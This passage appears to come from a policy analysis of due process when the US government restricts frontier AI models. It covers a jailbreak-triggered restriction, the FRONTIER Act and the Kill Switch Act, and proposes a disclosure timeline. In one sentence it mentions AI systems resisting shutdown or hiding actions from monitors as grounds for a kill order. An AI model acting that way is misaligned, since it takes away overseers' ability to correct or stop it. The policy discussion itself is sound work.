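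The Center for American Progress asks for mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a way for Congress to override a restriction. It does not specify what officials should disclose or by when. It wants the same protections to apply whatever legal authority officials use, which would stop them from choosing the authority with the fewest duties. It accepts that a president may need clear authority to restrict models temporarily, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

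On the night of the June order, Anthropic asked for a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts", as S&P Global reported. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), from the same month, sets out options for such a process. Under one option, an agency would have to ask a court to impose a restriction. If the danger was imminent, the agency could act first, but the restriction would end after a set period unless a court upheld it.

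Another option, which would suit developers, including Anthropic, is to stop the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk. The agency could act only on listed violations, such as a missing risk report, or if the developer or an independent evaluator found significant catastrophic risk. The developer would then normally know about the finding already. But if the government learned of a jailbreak from a spy, it couldn't act on that information until the developer or an evaluator reached the same conclusion.

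Before the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, had called for binding rules modelled on aviation safety. In November he returned to the subject in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), where he also proposed letting the government block risky training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists the essay's five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the labs, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. These are mostly duties for developers. The evaluators might make disclosure easier, because someone who works inside a lab can show its engineers which version failed. They would be less help with a finding from an intelligence agency.

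### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on July 23 with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and four others. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows it in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, with no action recorded after that day. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to start again.

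The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary could issue a provisional order before finishing the investigation, but would normally have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem first. If there was no time for that, the Secretary would have to explain why in writing. Every order would have to include:

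- the acts or circumstances that create the risk, described "with reasonable particularity";
- the basis for the order, which may be preliminary at first;
- the criteria for ending the order;
- any corrective action that would remove the risk.

Lutnick's June 12 letter contained none of these beyond a general risk of diversion. Under the bill, the Secretary must also end an order once the developer has met the order's criteria, and must respond within 14 days to a request to end it.

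The bill does not require the Secretary to hand over the evidence before a hearing. The developer has 10 days to ask for one, and the Secretary has 30 days from the request to hold it and decide. At the hearing, the Secretary must provide "all information" behind the order and show that adequate evidence supports it. If Anthropic had asked for a hearing on June 15, the Secretary could have waited until July 15 to provide the evidence and decide, after the restriction on Fable 5 had ended on June 30.

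The FRONTIER Act allows redactions when the Secretary publishes an order and a classified annex when the Secretary reports to Congress, but its hearing clause has no exception for classified information. A developer could argue that the drafters left the exception out deliberately, since they provided for secrecy in the other two places. The government would answer that Congress must speak much more clearly before a law is read to require officials to show secrets to people without clearances. Congress should settle this before it passes the bill, because the question would arise the first time a Secretary relied on a secret source.

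The bill has other weak points. The Secretary must prepare a technical assessment only if the department has published methods that bear on the finding, so the Secretary can avoid this duty by publishing none. The Secretary also chooses the hearing officer. Except for certain constitutional claims, courts could not review a provisional order until a final one replaced it. A provisional order can last 45 days, so the entire Fable 5 restriction would have fit within the period without ordinary court review. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it on a new finding. A developer could challenge a final order as arbitrary, which it cannot do with an export order today.

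The bill's process would be the only way for officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, but they could avoid it by giving a different reason. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Amazon's jailbreak might well not have met that threshold. Lutnick could then have sent the same export letter, citing diversion to military intelligence, and Anthropic would have had to prove that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason. The Center for American Progress's proposal avoids this problem because it does not depend on the reason officials give.

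### The Kill Switch Act and the Great American AI Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a different bill on the same day, according to the Office of Representative Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a developer to slow down or shut off an AI system after certain incidents, including the system resisting shutdown, hiding its actions from its monitors, or causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage through unintended conduct.

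The Secretary would have to report the incident and the decision to Congress, but the bill does not require the Secretary to explain either to the developer. The developer would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, and the Secretary would have five days to reply. If the Secretary did not reply, the request would be denied. The developer could also go to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days. A developer might often know about the incident already, since the bill requires it to report incidents within 15 days of learning of them. But if an intelligence agency had noticed the incident first, the developer would have two days to contest a decision based on an incident it had never seen.

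The bill's definition fits jailbreaks poorly. In the Fable 5 case, a person persuaded the model to help, and the model did not resist its operators. The definition also excludes anything that happens during structured testing.

The third measure, the Great American AI Act, came before the order. Obernolte and Trahan published it on June 4, eight days before Lutnick's letter (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). It is a draft for comment, and LawAI notes that nobody had formally introduced it. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, its main rules for frontier models cover transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and independent verification. These rules would give the government more information about developers but would not require it to tell developers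 anything. The FRONTIER Act grew out of the same project and added the emergency orders.

### The case against a fixed duty

At Kessler's hearing in July, Representative Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the Commerce Department's policies instead of paying for more enforcement. Kessler said he doubted that more regulation would bring more national security. S&P Global does not report a longer argument, but an official could add that a list of required disclosures would fit past cases better than new ones, and that officials following it might spend their first hours on paperwork.

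*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) supports requiring government approval before developers release dangerous models, but warns that administrative procedure may be too slow for AI. It also advises regulators to define what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. This matters for a disclosure duty because a statute that limits when officials may restrict a model could give the developer a right that due process protects, and officials might then owe the developer more than the statute lists.

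The objection about speed is strong against a duty to explain before acting but much weaker against a duty to explain afterwards, because the only delay is the time it takes to write the few lines that must accompany the order.

Leaks are a harder problem, because a written finding can spread further than a telephone call and lasts longer. A fixed list can also give away secrets through what is left out, a risk officials would not face if they could choose what to disclose. If the rules require six items and the developer receives five, it can guess that the sixth is secret, and perhaps that a spy supplied it.

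Officials also fear that developers will stall, and their account of the June 12 calls describes similar behavior. A developer with a right to documents could complain about each missing page without fixing anything. The FRONTIER Act deals with this by keeping the order in force during the hearing and letting the Secretary quickly reject repeated requests that contain nothing new.

Finally, a strict duty may push officials back to informal requests by phone. If an order requires written reasons and a request does not, a cautious lawyer at the Commerce Department will recommend the request. Any duty therefore has to cover some requests too.

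### An illustrative procedure

The following procedure is only an illustration. It borrows from the bills, the EU rules and the drug regulator's clinical holds, but nobody has proposed it in this form. It would apply whichever legal power officials used, and also to a request if officials mentioned a penalty for refusing.

| Deadline | What the developer receives | If officials miss it |
|---|---|---|
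| With the order | Legal basis, stated concern, models covered, the finding in a sentence or two, a technical contact, and whether a repair could end the restriction | The order does not take effect |
| Within 3 days | The method, version, safeguard settings, outputs, number of attempts and any comparison with other models, plus written conditions for lifting | The department head must explain the delay to Congress and a review panel |
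| Within 10 days | A summary of the remaining evidence, and answers to any points the developer raised by day 7 | The developer may restore the model with the described behaviour blocked |
| Within 30 days | Full written reasons, and the panel's decision to confirm, narrow or end the restriction | The restriction ends, unless a judge extends it by up to 14 days |

Officials need to do very little to meet the first deadline, because if they have decided to restrict a model, they must already know what they believe about it. Three days is enough to copy an existing test record, and Congress would receive its notice at the same time as under the FRONTIER Act. The three-day deadline also gives the developer time to search its logs before deleting them.

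The consequences of missing the deadline start small because an official's delay alone should not put a dangerous model back on the market. The drug regulator likewise keeps a trial on hold after a missed deadline. De Mooy's default to release suits a model under routine review better than one that officials think is already helping attackers. But a restriction with no end date gives officials little reason to finish the paperwork, so this restriction ends after 30 days, with a possible extension if the danger is real and the paperwork is late.

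Only the head of the department could grant an exception to the disclosure duty, in writing and for one item at a time. Each exception would last 10 days unless the department head renewed it. The department head would hold this power because a judge, though more independent, would be harder to reach outside working hours, and senior officials are less likely than their staff to sign routine exceptions. The department head would have to tell the panel what harm disclosure would cause and offer the developer a substitute, such as a broader description or a result from the government's own tests. No exception could cover the legal basis or whether a repair would help.

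The notice to the developer would always use the same words, whether officials were protecting a spy, a test or another company's secrets, so that an omission would reveal less. Officials could withhold information but could not give a false reason. A false reason would send the engineers looking for the wrong flaw, and developers would stop trusting true reasons.

The panel would have three members with security clearances, at least two of them technical experts, and none from the department that issued the order. Like British special advocates, they could question secret evidence, but they would also have the technical knowledge to spot a faulty test. They would be slower than a single official, but they would not need to act until the restriction was in force.

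To limit delay, the developer's requests would never suspend the restriction, and the developer would have to send the panel all its complaints about missing material together. Officials would have to give the developer their final reasons and publish a redacted version, even if they lifted the restriction early. Otherwise they could settle every case before day 30, and later developers would have no published reasons to learn from.

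### The Fable 5 order under this procedure

Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic on Friday, June 12, so the deadlines would have fallen on June 15, June 22 and July 12.

| Date | What officials would have owed Anthropic | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| June 12 | A sentence saying that Fable 5 finds software flaws when someone asks it to fix code | Officials gave an outline by telephone |
| June 15 | Amazon's prompts, outputs and number of attempts, and conditions for lifting | Anthropic's engineers met officials in Washington |
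| June 22 | An answer to the claim that other models could do the same | The talks continued, with no published answer |
| July 12 | Full reasons and the panel's decision | The restriction had already ended |

The procedure would hardly have slowed the order. Officials could have put what they said by telephone into one sentence of the letter, and that would have prevented much of the later argument about what they had said.

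The June 15 deadline would have helped most. Officials would have had to choose one of their several conditions for lifting the restriction, or admit that no repair by Anthropic would be enough. Anthropic could have started on a classifier that Monday, knowing what standard it had to meet.

But the procedure could not have made the officials agree. Under pressure to write something down, they might have demanded a model that nobody could jailbreak. Anthropic could have objected that no developer can meet that condition, but the panel would not have ruled on the objection until July 12. An earlier ruling on impossible conditions would fix this, but it would add a step during an emergency.

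Amazon's report would also have caused difficulty, because officials might not have known how many times its researchers had tried the request. They could have sent only what they had and repeated the test themselves. The reported suspicion that a China-linked group had access to Mythos would have been harder to handle. If it influenced the order, Lutnick would have had to state it as a second finding or sign an exception for it. Either way, Anthropic would have known that a better classifier might not be enough.

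### A finding that depends on one person

Now suppose a source inside a criminal group contacts an American intelligence agency on a Friday morning. The group has got Larkfield's model, Tern, to write code that can shut down pumps at water-treatment plants, and plans to use the code on Monday. The source has seen the code but not the prompt. Only three people know about the plan, and the group would kill anyone it suspected of talking.

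The department head signs an exception within the hour and the order goes out. Larkfield learns that Tern can produce attack code for industrial equipment, that a repair might end the restriction, and that officials are withholding the rest. "Industrial equipment" is broader than "water pumps", so the information could have come from many sources. The procedure has worked so far, because it has taken officials only an hour and Larkfield knows more than Anthropic learned from its letter.

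The restriction itself may still expose the source. If Tern goes offline three days before the attack, the group will wonder why, however carefully officials wrote the notice. A disclosure rule can't settle whether to restrict Tern at all, and officials might prefer to leave it running and warn the water plants instead.

On Monday the officials must give Larkfield a method they don't have. Government testers have spent the weekend trying to get pump code out of Tern. If they have succeeded with a prompt of their own, the officials can send Larkfield that prompt and its outputs without mentioning the source, and the engineers can begin a repair. The repair may not block the group's method, but the prompt gives Larkfield something to test. If the testers have failed, the department head extends the exception to the test details, and Larkfield receives only a note that the government has not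 reproduced the problem. That note is useful because it suggests the finding may be wrong.

By day 10 the planned date has passed. If the agency has moved the source to safety, the main reason for secrecy is gone and officials can explain far more. If the source is still inside the group, the department head can renew the exception. But the panel can now ask how the source knew the code came from Tern, since a member of the group might have named the wrong model. Larkfield can't ask this because it doesn't know there is a source.

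The procedure is hardest to apply on day 30 if nobody has reproduced the attack and the source still insists that it works. The panel could end the restriction and risk letting the group use Tern again, or it could keep Larkfield's product off the market on one person's word, which the company has had no chance to answer. A compromise would let Tern return with all requests for industrial control code blocked. Larkfield would then lose the engineers who use Tern for legitimate work on industrial control equipment, and it would not know when it could lift the block.
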